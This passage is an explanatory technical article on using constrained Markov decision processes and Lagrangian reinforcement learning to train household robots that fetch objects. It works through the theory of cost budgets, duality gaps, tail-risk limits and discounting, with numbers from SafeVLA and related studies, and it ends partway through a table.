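# Training household robots with constrained Markov decision processes

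## Household robots and the case for separating reward from safety cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a task in which a decision-maker tries to perform as well as possible while keeping some measure of harm under a set limit. When roboticists use a CMDP to train a robot, the robot earns a reward for finishing its task, and a separate tally records what it hit or broke on the way. The training procedure searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the expected tally within the limit. Since 2025, researchers have applied this method to robots that drive through a home, find an object and pick it up. This combination of driving and using an arm is called mobile manipulation.

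A wheeled robot with one arm gets the instruction "find a mug and pick it up". It leaves the living room, bumps the door on its way into the hall, crosses two more rooms and spots the mug on a kitchen shelf. It grips the mug, then knocks a glass off the shelf as it pulls its arm back. This counts as a success, so the success rate (the share of episodes in which the robot completes its task) goes up as much as it would have if the robot had not hit the door or the glass.

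Developers mostly report task success. In September 2026 the California company Figure published results for its humanoid robots in 30 homes that were new to them, where the robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56% of the trials, against 9% for a model that lacked the company's dataset of human behaviour. A trial counted only if the robot finished the whole task, which is a demanding standard but doesn't show whether the robot damaged any furniture.

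### How a robot learns a household task

A robot's policy is the rule that picks its next action. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and the actions can be quite coarse. Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *SPOC*, gave a wheeled, one-armed Stretch robot 20 actions to choose from. It could drive 20 centimetres forward or back, turn its base by 6 or 30 degrees, move its arm by 2 or 10 centimetres, rotate its gripper by 10 degrees, pick up objects, put them down, mark a subtask as done, or stop. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the last action.

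The state is everything about the world that affects what happens next, such as the positions of the walls and the robot, and how close a glass is to the edge of a shelf. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state are assumed to depend only on the current state and action. A household robot never has access to the full state, only to observations. SPOC's observations are images from two colour cameras set at right angles, one facing the direction of travel and the other facing the arm.

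At each step, the robot receives a reward, a number that scores its progress on the task. Reinforcement learning trains the robot by trial and error, making actions that led to more reward more likely. It usually maximises a discounted total, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the main study of household robots under explicit safety limits, sets γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 300 steps away for about 5%.

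Learning by trial and error from scratch works poorly in a house, because a robot that moves at random will almost never fetch a mug and so almost never receives a reward to learn from. Imitation learning avoids this problem by using recordings of an expert doing the task and training the network to give high probability to the expert's action at each step. The expert for SPOC was a software planner that had access to the true layout of each simulated house and took the shortest path. Ehsani and colleagues used it to generate millions of frames in roughly 200,000 simulated houses. Across four kinds of task, the resulting policy succeeded on average 49.9% of the time in simulated houses not used in training.

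The weakness of imitation is drift. A small error puts the robot in a situation the expert never encountered, where the policy has no example to follow, so the next error is likely to be larger. If the expert is a planner that always takes a clear path, its demonstrations include no examples of what to do when the robot's base is already wedged against a door frame.

Hu, Hendrix and colleagues (2024), in *FLaRe*, therefore added a second stage. They fine-tuned the SPOC policy, which means they trained it further, using reinforcement learning in simulation. Its success rate at finding an object and picking it up rose from 14.0% to 66.9%. A comparison method that used reinforcement learning without the imitation stage scored zero on the same task, even with a reward that experts designed by hand to guide it step by step.

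FLaRe's reward is binary and depends only on whether the robot completed the instruction. This saves the designers a lot of work, but it also creates the safety problem, because a fetch that breaks a glass earns the same reward as a clean one. Discounting can even favor the less careful fetch. At a γ of 0.99, a fetch that ends ten steps sooner is worth about a tenth more, even if the robot scraped something to save the time.

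Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input and output robot actions. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe a typical VLA as having an image encoder, a large language model that combines the images with the instruction, and a decoder that turns the result into movements. They treat RT-2, which represented robot actions as tokens for a language model to generate, as the turning point. Later systems such as π0 produce smooth, high-frequency motion instead of tokens. SPOC has a text encoder but no large language model, though Zhang and colleagues still count it as a VLA, and it fits the broad definition above.

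### Why long tasks make safety harder

Fetching something takes many steps. A robot that moves 20 centimetres at a time needs 50 forward moves to cross ten metres of floor, plus more steps to turn, search and reach. Ehsani and colleagues prepared their network for episodes of up to about 1,000 steps. Small risks add up over that many steps. If a policy touches something it should not on only 1% of its steps, it will average three contacts over 300 steps. If the contacts are independent, only about one episode in twenty will have none.

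The robot also sees only a small part of the house at any moment. It can pass a chair, turn so that the chair leaves both camera images, and reverse into it a few steps later. SPOC's network can draw on earlier frames, so it may still have the information needed to avoid the chair. But a reward for completion alone encourages the network to remember the chair only if hitting it would spoil the fetch.

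In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robotic manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) describe failures over long tasks as delayed, compounding and only partly observable. A robot can mistake one object for another in the first minute and do no harm until it touches the object much later. They also warn that unsafe behaviour can persist even when a robot appears to succeed. Damage in a home, such as a broken glass, is often permanent. Li and colleagues contrast this with harmful text, which a filter can catch after a model has produced it.

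To measure safety in failed attempts, Zhang and colleagues built scenes with unfamiliar goals and instructions, in which the policies had practically no chance of success, and counted violations. The SPOC policy, trained by imitation alone, had an average cumulative cost of 14.63 per episode. FLaRe, the same policy after fine-tuning for task completion, averaged 71.68, while a policy fine-tuned with a limit on violations averaged 2.20. Fine-tuning for task completion made the robot much better at its job, but it also seems to have made the robot commit many more violations when it failed. A likely reason is that a failed episode earns no reward however the robot behaves, so the robot loses no reward by pushing at the same door for the fiftieth time, and the push might open it.

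Zhang and colleagues print a log from the task "find a bed" that is consistent with this. In the first entry, the cameras show a wall, a table and a door, and the robot moves ahead and collides with the door. The second entry is identical. The door was in plain view both times, so poor perception is a weak explanation for the collisions.

### Cost as a second signal

The first step in fixing this is to have the simulator return a separate cost alongside the reward at each step, typically 1 if the robot has just committed a violation and 0 otherwise. The mug episode would then end with a reward for the mug and a cost of 2, one for the door and one for the glass. People decide what counts as a violation; Zhang and colleagues wrote tests for five kinds of household hazard. Costs can also be graded. *CRAX (2026)*, a benchmark for simulated robots, assigns a flat cost for breaking a speed limit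 but a cost that rises the deeper a robot strays into a hazardous region.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, gives the fullest argument for separating reward from safety cost. They divide a specification into "do"s and "don't"s and point out that the "don't"s transfer better between tasks. A reward for assembling one product is of little help in assembling another, but "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. The same is true in a home, where the tasks change by the hour but the robot must always avoid breaking the glassware.

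Ray and colleagues raise a serious objection themselves, which is that people leave things out when they write cost functions. If nobody includes spilled water, a robot can flood the kitchen and incur zero cost. On this view, adding a cost signal merely moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. They answer that designers can learn costs from human judgements, just as they learn rewards. That is fair, but it concedes that a cost signal protects only against the harms it covers.

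A designer can use the cost in two ways. The first is to multiply it by a constant weight and subtract it from the reward as a fixed penalty. The designer must then decide how many broken glasses a fetched mug is worth. Suppose completion earns 1 and each violation loses 0.1. Leaving discounting aside, the mug episode, with two violations, scores 0.8, and the robot would still score higher than by doing nothing even with nine violations. If the penalty is raised to 0.6, the same episode scores −0.2, which is worse than standing still. Training may then find a way to fetch the mug with fewer violations, or it may produce a robot that does not move.

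The other way is to set a cost budget outside the reward. The designer states how much total cost is acceptable per episode on average, and the training procedure looks for the best policy within that limit. OpenAI illustrated the difference with a self-driving car when it released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test environments. The car earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the engineers fix the fine at the start and trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a budget, they instead choose an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

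Designers can't tell in advance what behaviour a given exchange rate between reward and cost will produce. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot ran but incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. The designer can only try weights until one works, and each try takes a complete training run. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example from outside robotics, in which at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero and a systematic search for the right weight took seven runs.

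Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated safety limit makes a company easier to hold accountable. This matters more for a product in people's homes than for a laboratory benchmark. Anyone can check the limit against what the robot does and see when the company relaxes it. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes safety, but it looks like routine tuning.

Ray and colleagues also argue that a fixed penalty does nothing to keep the robot safe during training, even if the finished policy is safe. They expected training to move into the real world, where this would matter a great deal. The argument carries less weight for household robots because SPOC, FLaRe and SafeVLA all learned in simulation, where breaking objects does no real damage.

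Budgets also have drawbacks. A budget of two violations per episode permits those violations, and because it applies to the average, one very destructive run can be offset by many clean ones. Ramirez and colleagues also accept that a penalty is more natural for a soft preference, or wherever no clear threshold exists. This applies to much of housekeeping, since few people could say how many scuffs on the skirting board they would accept for each mug the robot handles. Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20% of the cost that FLaRe settled at. Anyone can check whether a robot meets that limit, but it is based on how a careless robot behaves rather than on a household's own standard.

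### From operations research to household robots

Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference for the framework. For problems with finitely many states and known transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy within the limits. A house seen through two cameras does not fit this description, and methods for complex robots lagged behind for years.

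Achiam and colleagues applied the framework to neural-network policies in 2017, with an algorithm designed to stay close to the limits at every update. Their networks were tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and controlled simulated bodies that ran in circles or gathered apples while avoiding bombs. Two years later, a team at OpenAI that included Achiam proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration and released Safety Gym for comparing methods. Lagrangian methods, which are simpler algorithms that adjust the penalty for exceeding the limits during training, did better there than the 2017 algorithm.

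Constrained training reached household robots partly through work on chatbots. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, trains a language model to be helpful while keeping a separate measure of harmfulness under a limit. Zhang and colleagues drew on it when they fine-tuned SPOC in 2025. They describe their work as the first systematic attempt to build explicit safety constraints into vision-language-action models (VLAs).

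## What the theory of constrained Markov decision processes guarantees

A cost budget helps a household robot only if training can find a good policy within it and if staying within it prevents the episodes people worry about. How much it protects against those episodes depends on how the designer states the limit. Like most work on constrained reinforcement learning, SafeVLA limits the average cost across episodes, which can stay within the budget even if some episodes are very bad.

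### The formal definition

A CMDP has seven parts, (S, A, P, r, {(cᵢ, bᵢ)}, μ, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state after an action, and μ gives the probability of each starting state. The reward function r and the discount factor γ are the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. A CMDP adds the pairs (cᵢ, bᵢ), each consisting of a cost function cᵢ and its limit bᵢ.

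Every policy π then has an expected total reward and, for each cost function, an expected total cost:

R(π) = E[ Σₜ γ^t r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Cᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ γ^t cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

E is the average over all randomness, including the starting state, the policy's choices and how the world responds. The feasible set contains every policy with Cᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for all i, and the objective is to find the feasible policy with the highest R(π). A policy that exceeds a limit even slightly is excluded, however high its reward. Staying far below a limit does not improve a policy's ranking within the feasible set.

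Zhang and colleagues adapt this framework to robots that take instructions. They add a set of written instructions and make the reward, but not the costs, depend on the instruction l, since the robot should be rewarded for different things when told "find a bed" and "find a mug". The policy chooses an action based on l and a history hₜ, which contains the last H observations and the actions between them. Each observation combines camera images with the robot's readings of its own body.

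The simulator computes costs from the true state, including objects the robot can't see, such as a chair behind it. Some costs also depend on the past, such as the cost for hitting an obstacle the robot saw a few steps earlier, so the state must include some recent history to fit the definition of a constrained Markov decision process. The notation allows a separate budget for each kind of violation, but the training procedure adds all five kinds into one cost with one limit, so bumping a door uses as much of the budget as touching a hot stove.

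### Occupancy measures

Searching directly over policies is awkward because averaging two good policies can produce a bad one. Suppose one policy passes a table on the left and another passes it on the right. A policy that averages their action probabilities at every step will move back and forth in front of the table and may well hit it.

The standard way around this, which Altman sets out in his 1999 book, is to describe a policy by where it spends its time. Its occupancy measure is a discounted count of how often the robot takes action a in state s:

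d(s, a) = Σₜ γ^t Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The expected reward is then the sum of d(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, and the expected cost is the same sum with c in place of r. Both are linear in d. Not every table of numbers is a possible occupancy measure, because the robot can't be in the kitchen without having got there. The visits to each state must equal the starts in that state plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

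Σₐ d(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a)

These conditions are also linear, so the whole problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a budget adds just one more linear inequality. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows how to recover the policy from the solution: dividing d(s, a) by its total over all actions in state s gives the probability of each action in that state.

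The program has a variable for every combination of state and action, so it is far too large to solve for a real house, but we can still use its structure to learn what the best policies look like. Without constraints, some optimal policy picks a single action in each state. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, some optimal policy needs at most M extra actions in total across all states. With one budget, the robot therefore needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

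### The Lagrangian and the price of safety

The Lagrangian method replaces the budget with a charge. For a single cost, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − b)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is zero or more. With λ fixed, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. Let D(λ) be the highest value any policy reaches. D(λ) is never below the best reward within the budget, because a policy within the budget has C(π) − b ≤ 0 and loses nothing from the charge. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes D(λ) as low as possible. The difference between this lowest value and the best reward within the budget is the duality gap.

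Suppose a robot can fetch a mug by one of two routes. The fast route succeeds 90% of the time and always costs 4. The careful route succeeds 70% of the time and costs 1 in half of its episodes and 0 in the rest, for an average cost of 0.5. The budget is 2, and there is no discounting.

Let x be the share of episodes in which the robot takes the fast route. The average cost is 0.5 + 3.5x, which reaches the budget of 2 at x = 3/7. The success rate is 0.7 + 0.2x, which rises with x, so the best policy uses the whole budget. It takes the fast route in 3/7 of episodes, or about 43%, and succeeds 78.6% of the time.

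The Lagrangian gives the same answer. The fast route scores 0.9 − 2λ, the careful route scores 0.7 + 1.5λ, and D(λ) is the larger of the two. As λ increases, the first score falls and the second rises, so D(λ) is lowest where they are equal, at λ = 0.2/3.5, or about 0.057. Both routes score about 0.786 there, which equals the best success rate within the budget, so the duality gap is zero.

The value 0.057 is the increase in success probability from relaxing the safety budget by one unit of average cost. If the household raised the budget from 2 to 3, the robot could take the fast route 5/7 of the time and succeed 84.3% of the time, a gain of 5.7 percentage points. Above a budget of 4, the value is zero because the robot could already take the fast route every time.

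With a fixed penalty of 0.05, the fast route scores 0.80 and the careful route 0.775, so the robot always takes the fast route and uses twice the budget. At 0.06 the careful route scores higher, so the robot always takes that and leaves three quarters of the budget unused. At 0.057 the two routes and every mixture of them score the same, so maximising the penalised reward doesn't select the right mixture over the others.

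Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a monitoring task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in a third region. When the weights on the two requirements are both 1, every policy gets the same weighted reward. With any other weights, no policy that maximises the weighted reward meets both requirements. They conclude that one can't, in general, stop a Lagrangian training run and call the current policy optimal. The policies meet the requirements only on average over the run.

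One remedy is to save every policy from the training run and draw one at random each time, which is impractical when each policy is a large network. Another is to give the policy λ as an input and keep adjusting λ while the agent works, so that a robot would become more careful after several high-cost episodes. Neither remedy is available to a developer who ships a single finished network.

The two-route example probably overstates the problem for a robot trained in thousands of houses. As the penalty rises, such a robot could switch to the careful route in one cramped house after another, so its average cost would fall in small steps. Some fixed penalty would then bring the average cost close to the budget, though the designer would still have to find that penalty.

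### When the duality gap is zero

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved that the gap is zero, as in the two-route example, whenever rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. The second requirement, known as Slater's condition, holds in the example because the careful route has a cost of 0.5 against a budget of 2. Mathematicians normally expect a zero gap only in convex problems, and this problem is not convex in the policy.

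The proof uses occupancy measures. Let V(b) be the best reward available with budget b, and take the best policies for two different budgets. Any weighted average of their occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy. Because reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure d, an equal mix of the two has the average of their rewards and the average of their costs. V(b) therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, so it is concave. At any budget that satisfies Slater's condition, a straight line can touch the curve from above, and the line's slope is the optimal λ. In the example, V(b) rises from 0.7 at a budget of 0.5 to 0.9 at a budget of 4, with a constant slope of 0.057.

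Slater's condition also implies that the optimal λ is at most the reward a safe policy gives up divided by the room it leaves under the budget. The careful route gives up 0.086 and leaves 1.5, so λ is at most 0.057. If the budget were exactly 0.5, the careful route would leave no room, so this upper limit would disappear and any λ above 0.057 would be optimal. If the budget were below 0.5, neither route would be within it, whatever the value of λ.

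The theorem assumes that the policy has access to the state, which a household robot lacks. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) extends the result to policies that act on a "superstate" from a finite set, which stands in for the hidden state. This makes the problem a linear program again, with zero gap, but the guarantee covers only policies that use this superstate. SPOC's network takes the last 100 steps as input, so if the superstate is that input, the guarantee excludes policies that use information about a chair that left the images 150 steps ago. There are also far too many possible 100-step videos for anyone to solve the program.

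The theorem also assumes fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which these probabilities can lie anywhere in a range and the policy must handle the worst case. In that example, the gap is above zero unless the range shrinks to a single value. This matters for robots that learn in simulation, because objects in a real kitchen slide and tip a little differently. A designer who wants the budget to hold across all plausible versions of a kitchen can't rely on the zero-gap theorem.

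### What neural networks and imperfect training lose

The zero-gap result assumes that training can choose from all possible policies and find the best one for each λ, but neural network training can do neither.

Paternain and colleagues bound the loss from using a network. Suppose that for every policy there is some setting of the network whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total, in every state. The value that the Lagrangian method reaches is then below the true optimum by at most

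(B₀ + λB) ε / (1 − γ)

where B₀ and B are the largest possible reward and cost in one step, and λ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly stricter budget. They describe this as almost no price to pay, which is true if ε is small enough. But 1/(1 − γ) is 100 at SafeVLA's γ of 0.99. With B₀ and B equal to 1, a λ of 0.057 and an ε of 0.01, the bound is 1.06. If a successful episode earns 1, this bound is compatible with a robot that never succeeds. To guarantee a loss below one percentage point, ε would have to be under about 0.0001. Real losses are probably far smaller than the worst case, but the theorem can't confirm that.

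They also concede that most policy networks in the literature can't approximate every distribution, because these networks output only a mean and sometimes a variance. Such a network can't represent a policy of going left or right but never straight on. SPOC chooses among 20 separate actions, so this limitation doesn't affect it.

Imperfect training adds a further loss to the guarantee. Paternain and colleagues assume that for every λ the learning algorithm gets within some δ of the best penalised reward, and the size of this loss depends on δ. Measuring δ for a vision-language-action model would require already knowing the best possible policy.

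They measured the duality gap in a small grid world, where an agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal and avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they computed the best route exactly for each λ, the gap effectively vanished. When they used a single learning step per update instead, the gap shrank more slowly and, according to their theory, settles only near zero. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases, which is somewhat reassuring. When they forced the policy to treat neighbouring squares alike, the gap grew, and with the coarsest grouping the agent failed to learn the task. A household robot is much further from meeting the theorem's assumptions than this agent, so whether it stays within its budget has to be measured.

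### What a limit on the average leaves open

Even a perfectly trained policy satisfies only the limit the designer wrote down. In the two-route example, 43% of episodes are fast, and each of these has a cost of 4, twice the budget. The careful episodes bring the average down to 2.

By Markov's inequality, a cost that is never negative and averages m has at most an m/k chance of reaching k or more. For the object-finding task, FLaRe's cumulative cost settled at about 11.6, so SafeVLA's budget, set at 20% of that, is 2.32. Meeting the budget therefore guarantees only that an episode has at most a 23.2% chance of a cumulative cost of 10 or more. Nothing stronger follows from the average alone, since a robot that commits ten violations in 23.2% of its episodes and none in the rest would meet the budget exactly. A robot that commits a hundred violations in one episode out of 44 and none in the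 others would also meet it.

SafeVLA did far better than this. Zhang and colleagues report that no test episode had a cost above 10 after constrained training. This result applies to one policy in a particular set of simulated houses, and the budget would have allowed episodes with much higher costs.

The average also covers different starting situations, including which house the robot is in. In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy can be best from every start, but in a constrained one, the best policy depends on the mix of starts. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* examines this dependence. A robot can therefore meet its budget by being gentle in roomy houses and rough in cramped ones, so a family in a cramped flat would experience the rough behaviour every day. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) report a simpler example in *Sauté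 RL*, where two standard methods that limit the average were tested on a simulated double pendulum. Both learned to put the task first from some starting positions and safety first from others.

A limit on the average can also lead to odd behaviour within an episode. Normally, by Bellman's principle of optimality, the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the robot has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that limits on expected values can produce a unique optimal policy that breaks this principle, whereas limits on each individual run do not. This might matter for a robot on the fast route, which carries on as before after its third contact, even though the limit is an average of 2, because careful episodes make up for it.

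### Limits on bad episodes

A designer can limit high-cost episodes directly. A chance constraint limits how often the cost passes a threshold, for example by allowing no more than 10% of episodes to have a cost above 2. It doesn't limit how far those episodes exceed the threshold. A constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes this into account by limiting the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 10%. An almost-sure constraint is the strictest of the three and requires the cost of an episode to stay within the budget with probability one.

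If the robot has to commit to one route at the start of each episode, these limits have the following effects in the two-route example:

| Limit on cost | Share of episodes on the fast route | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 2 | 42.9% | 78.6% |
| At most 10% of episodes above 2 | 10.0% | 72.0% |
| Worst 10% of episodes average at most 2 | 3.3% | 70.7% |
| No episode above 2 | 0% | 70.0% |

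With the CVaR limit, a third of the worst episodes are fast ones with a cost of 4 and the rest are careful ones with a cost of 1, so their average cost is 2. The limit removes almost all of the benefit of the fast route.

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, developed Lagrangian algorithms for chance constraints and CVaR. For a confidence level α, they write CVaR as the smallest value, over all numbers ν, of

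ν + E[ max(Z − ν, 0) ] / (1 − α)

where Z is the total cost of an episode and α = 0.9 corresponds to the worst 10%. Training can then adjust ν along with the policy and the multiplier. They proved that their algorithms converge only to locally optimal policies, and they tested them on an optimal stopping problem and on online advertising.

A tail limit also needs more data, because most episodes provide little information about the tail. SafeVLA's training ran 32 simulated environments at once, and the worst tenth of 32 episodes is about three. A risk estimate from three episodes would vary widely from one update to the next.

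To enforce an almost-sure limit, Sootla and colleagues let the policy see how much of the budget is left. They add a number z to the state, which starts at the full budget and changes at every step:

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cost at step t) / γ_c

γ_c is the discount factor for safety costs. When it is 1, as in the paper's experiments, z is the budget minus the costs so far. While z is zero or more, the agent receives its normal task signal. Once z falls below zero, every further step brings a large penalty n. In the ideal version, n is infinite, and any optimal policy with a finite expected penalty provably stays within the budget with probability one. Bellman's principle holds again because the remaining budget is now part of the state.

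If the robot could leave the fast route halfway, this would let it start fast, count its contacts, and switch to the careful route after the first one. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) gives a small example in which the right action depends on the remaining budget, so a policy based only on the state can't be optimal. Sootla and colleagues found much the same when they removed z from the double pendulum's state but kept the penalty. The policy left much of the budget unused and did worse at its task, apparently because it had no information about how much was left.

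In the pendulum swing-up task, three standard learning algorithms with this addition kept every test episode within the budget, while the methods that limit an average went over it in some episodes. In Safety Gym, a few episodes still went over the limit, and average task performance fell because the policy favored safety over the task in some episodes. The finite penalty is a compromise, because a very large n caused numerical problems and more outliers. Tests without violations also can't establish that the constraint holds with probability one, since even 300 such episodes are compatible with a true violation rate of about 1%.

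Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that an almost-sure limit can be too restrictive, that the larger state may slow learning, and that the method doesn't prevent violations during training. In a household where a pet can run under the wheels, there may be no policy that stays within a tight budget with certainty, and the theorem then gives no guarantee. The robot also has to track how much of its budget it has used. A simulator can supply that count, but a real robot may not detect that it knocked over a glass behind its arm.

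*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also gives the policy a remaining budget, but updates it using the cost the policy can expect from each state, so the overall limit still applies to the average. When nothing in the environment is random, this reduces to subtracting the actual costs. Reachability methods enforce hard limits differently, by working out the states from which a robot can still avoid harm.

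### Discounting over long episodes

The formal constraint in SafeVLA discounts costs in the same way as rewards. Discounting makes sense for rewards, since it is better to get a mug sooner, but much less sense for damage. At a γ of 0.99, a violation at step 300 has a weight of 0.049, and one at step 600 has a weight of 0.0024. With a discounted budget of 2.32, a robot that commits violations on its first three steps exceeds the limit, but one that commits none before step 300 and then commits them on 63 steps in a row stays within it.

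Fetching tasks make this worse. The robot drives first and uses its arm at the end, so the discount is heaviest when it is reaching between glasses on a shelf.

The gap is also large for a robot that makes mistakes at a steady rate. If it commits a violation on 2.32% of 600 steps, its discounted cost is about 2.3, just within the budget, but its undiscounted cost is 13.9, six times as much. Zhang and colleagues report undiscounted cumulative cost, and OpenAI reports undiscounted average episodic cost for Safety Gym, so neither figure shows whether a policy meets a discounted limit.

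The theory doesn't require discounting. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* shows that the duality gap is also zero for undiscounted total cost under suitable conditions, and *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves strong duality for long-run averages. Chow and colleagues dropped the discount for their chance constraints, arguing that future threats often matter as much as present ones. Household episodes end after a limited number of steps, so the undiscounted total is always finite.

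Zhang and colleagues seem to have done something in between. They derived the budget from FLaRe's undiscounted cost, and their training curves compare undiscounted cost with the limit, so the multiplier probably responds to the undiscounted total even though the formula includes a discount. The undiscounted total is the better choice for a home. But they list only one discount factor for training, 0.99, and it presumably also governs how the policy learns which actions lead to cost. If so, a violation's cost counts only about 5% as much toward an action taken 300 steps earlier as it would without discounting. This hardly matters for a collision, where the mistake usually comes a few steps before the impact, but it matters more for the delayed failures that Kim and colleagues describe.

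## How Lagrangian training adjusts the weight on safety

SafeVLA alternates between two updates to find a suitable λ while the policy is still learning. The first changes the network to increase reward and reduce cost at the current λ. The second raises λ if the measured cost is over the budget and lowers it otherwise. Researchers call this method PPO-Lagrangian because the first update uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

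### One training iteration

Zhang and colleagues start from the imitation-trained SPOC policy and run 32 copies of the simulator, four on each of eight graphics processors. Each iteration collects 128 steps from every copy, or 4,096 steps in total. They train for 15 million steps (about 3,700 iterations) on finding objects and 25 million (about 6,100 iterations) on fetching them.

At each step the simulator returns a reward rₜ and a combined cost cₜ. When a violation spans several steps, the last step receives the whole cost of 1, even if the mistake happened much earlier. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work to find a better way of assigning the cost.

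The next step is to estimate which actions led to better or worse results than usual. Two learned predictors, called critics, estimate the discounted future reward and the discounted future cost. The reward advantage Âʳ measures how much more reward followed an action than the reward critic predicted. The cost advantage Âᶜ is the equivalent for cost, so a positive value means the action led to more damage than expected. A single critic trained on r − λc would be simpler, but its predictions would go out of date whenever λ changed. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) gives this as the reason for keeping two critics.

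SafeVLA's advantage estimator sums the critic's prediction errors at later steps, weighting an error k steps later by (0.99 × 0.95)^k. This weight falls to about 5% after 50 steps. The estimator can still attribute a collision to an action taken 200 steps earlier, but only if the cost critic has learned to detect the danger building up in between.

PPO uses these advantages to change the probabilities of actions. Let ρ be the probability the new policy gives to an action, divided by the probability under the policy that collected the data. The reward loss is

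L_R = −E[ min( ρ Âʳ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âʳ ) ]

where "clip" holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is 0.1. If an action with a probability of 20% turned out well, training gains from raising that probability to 22% but gains nothing from going further. The brake is useful because SafeVLA goes over each batch four times, and the data describe the new policy less well with every pass.

The cost loss L_C has the same form, with Âᶜ in place of Âʳ. Training minimises the combined loss

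L = (L_R − λ L_C) / (1 + λ)

SafeVLA's published cost loss seems to contain a mistake. For an action that led to extra violations, training should lower ρ, and clipping should stop the decrease at 0.9. With min in the formula, the loss keeps improving as ρ falls to zero, so it doesn't stop one batch from almost eliminating the action. *PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses max for the cost, which applies the clipping on the correct side. The mistake may be only in SafeVLA's printed formula, not its software, and a separate cap on the size of each gradient would limit the harm in any case.

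Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost add up to one, with 1/(1 + λ) on reward and λ/(1 + λ) on cost. It doesn't change which policy is best at a given λ. Without the division, a λ of 9 would make the cost part of the gradient nine times as large as at a λ of 1. Stooke and colleagues introduced this rescaling because such large changes to the network can destabilise learning. But at a λ of 9, only a tenth of the weight is left for learning the task.

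The iteration ends with the multiplier:

λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + α (J_C − b)

J_C is the measured cost per episode, b is the budget and α is the step size. The rule also needs a floor of zero on λ, which Zhang and colleagues don't state. If λ were negative, training would reward the robot for violations.

### The first updates in numbers

The budget b for the object-finding task is 2.32. Zhang and colleagues start λ at 0.001 and set α to 0.035. If the first batch has an average cost of 11.6, the new multiplier is

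0.001 + 0.035 × (11.60 − 2.32) = 0.326

and cost gets 0.326/1.326 of the weight, or about a quarter. Before this update it had a tenth of one percent, so the first pass over the data trained the robot almost entirely on the task.

Many implementations don't apply this rule directly. They pass the violation J_C − b to Adam, an optimiser that neural-network training commonly uses. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. On the first update these are the same size, so λ moves by 0.035 whether the robot is over the budget by nine violations or by a tenth of one. The two rules diverge quickly if the cost stays at 11.6:

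| Updates at a cost of 11.6 | λ, written rule | Weight on cost | λ, Adam | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 25% | 0.04 | 3% |
| 10 | 3.25 | 76% | 0.35 | 26% |
| 50 | 16.2 | 94% | 1.75 | 64% |

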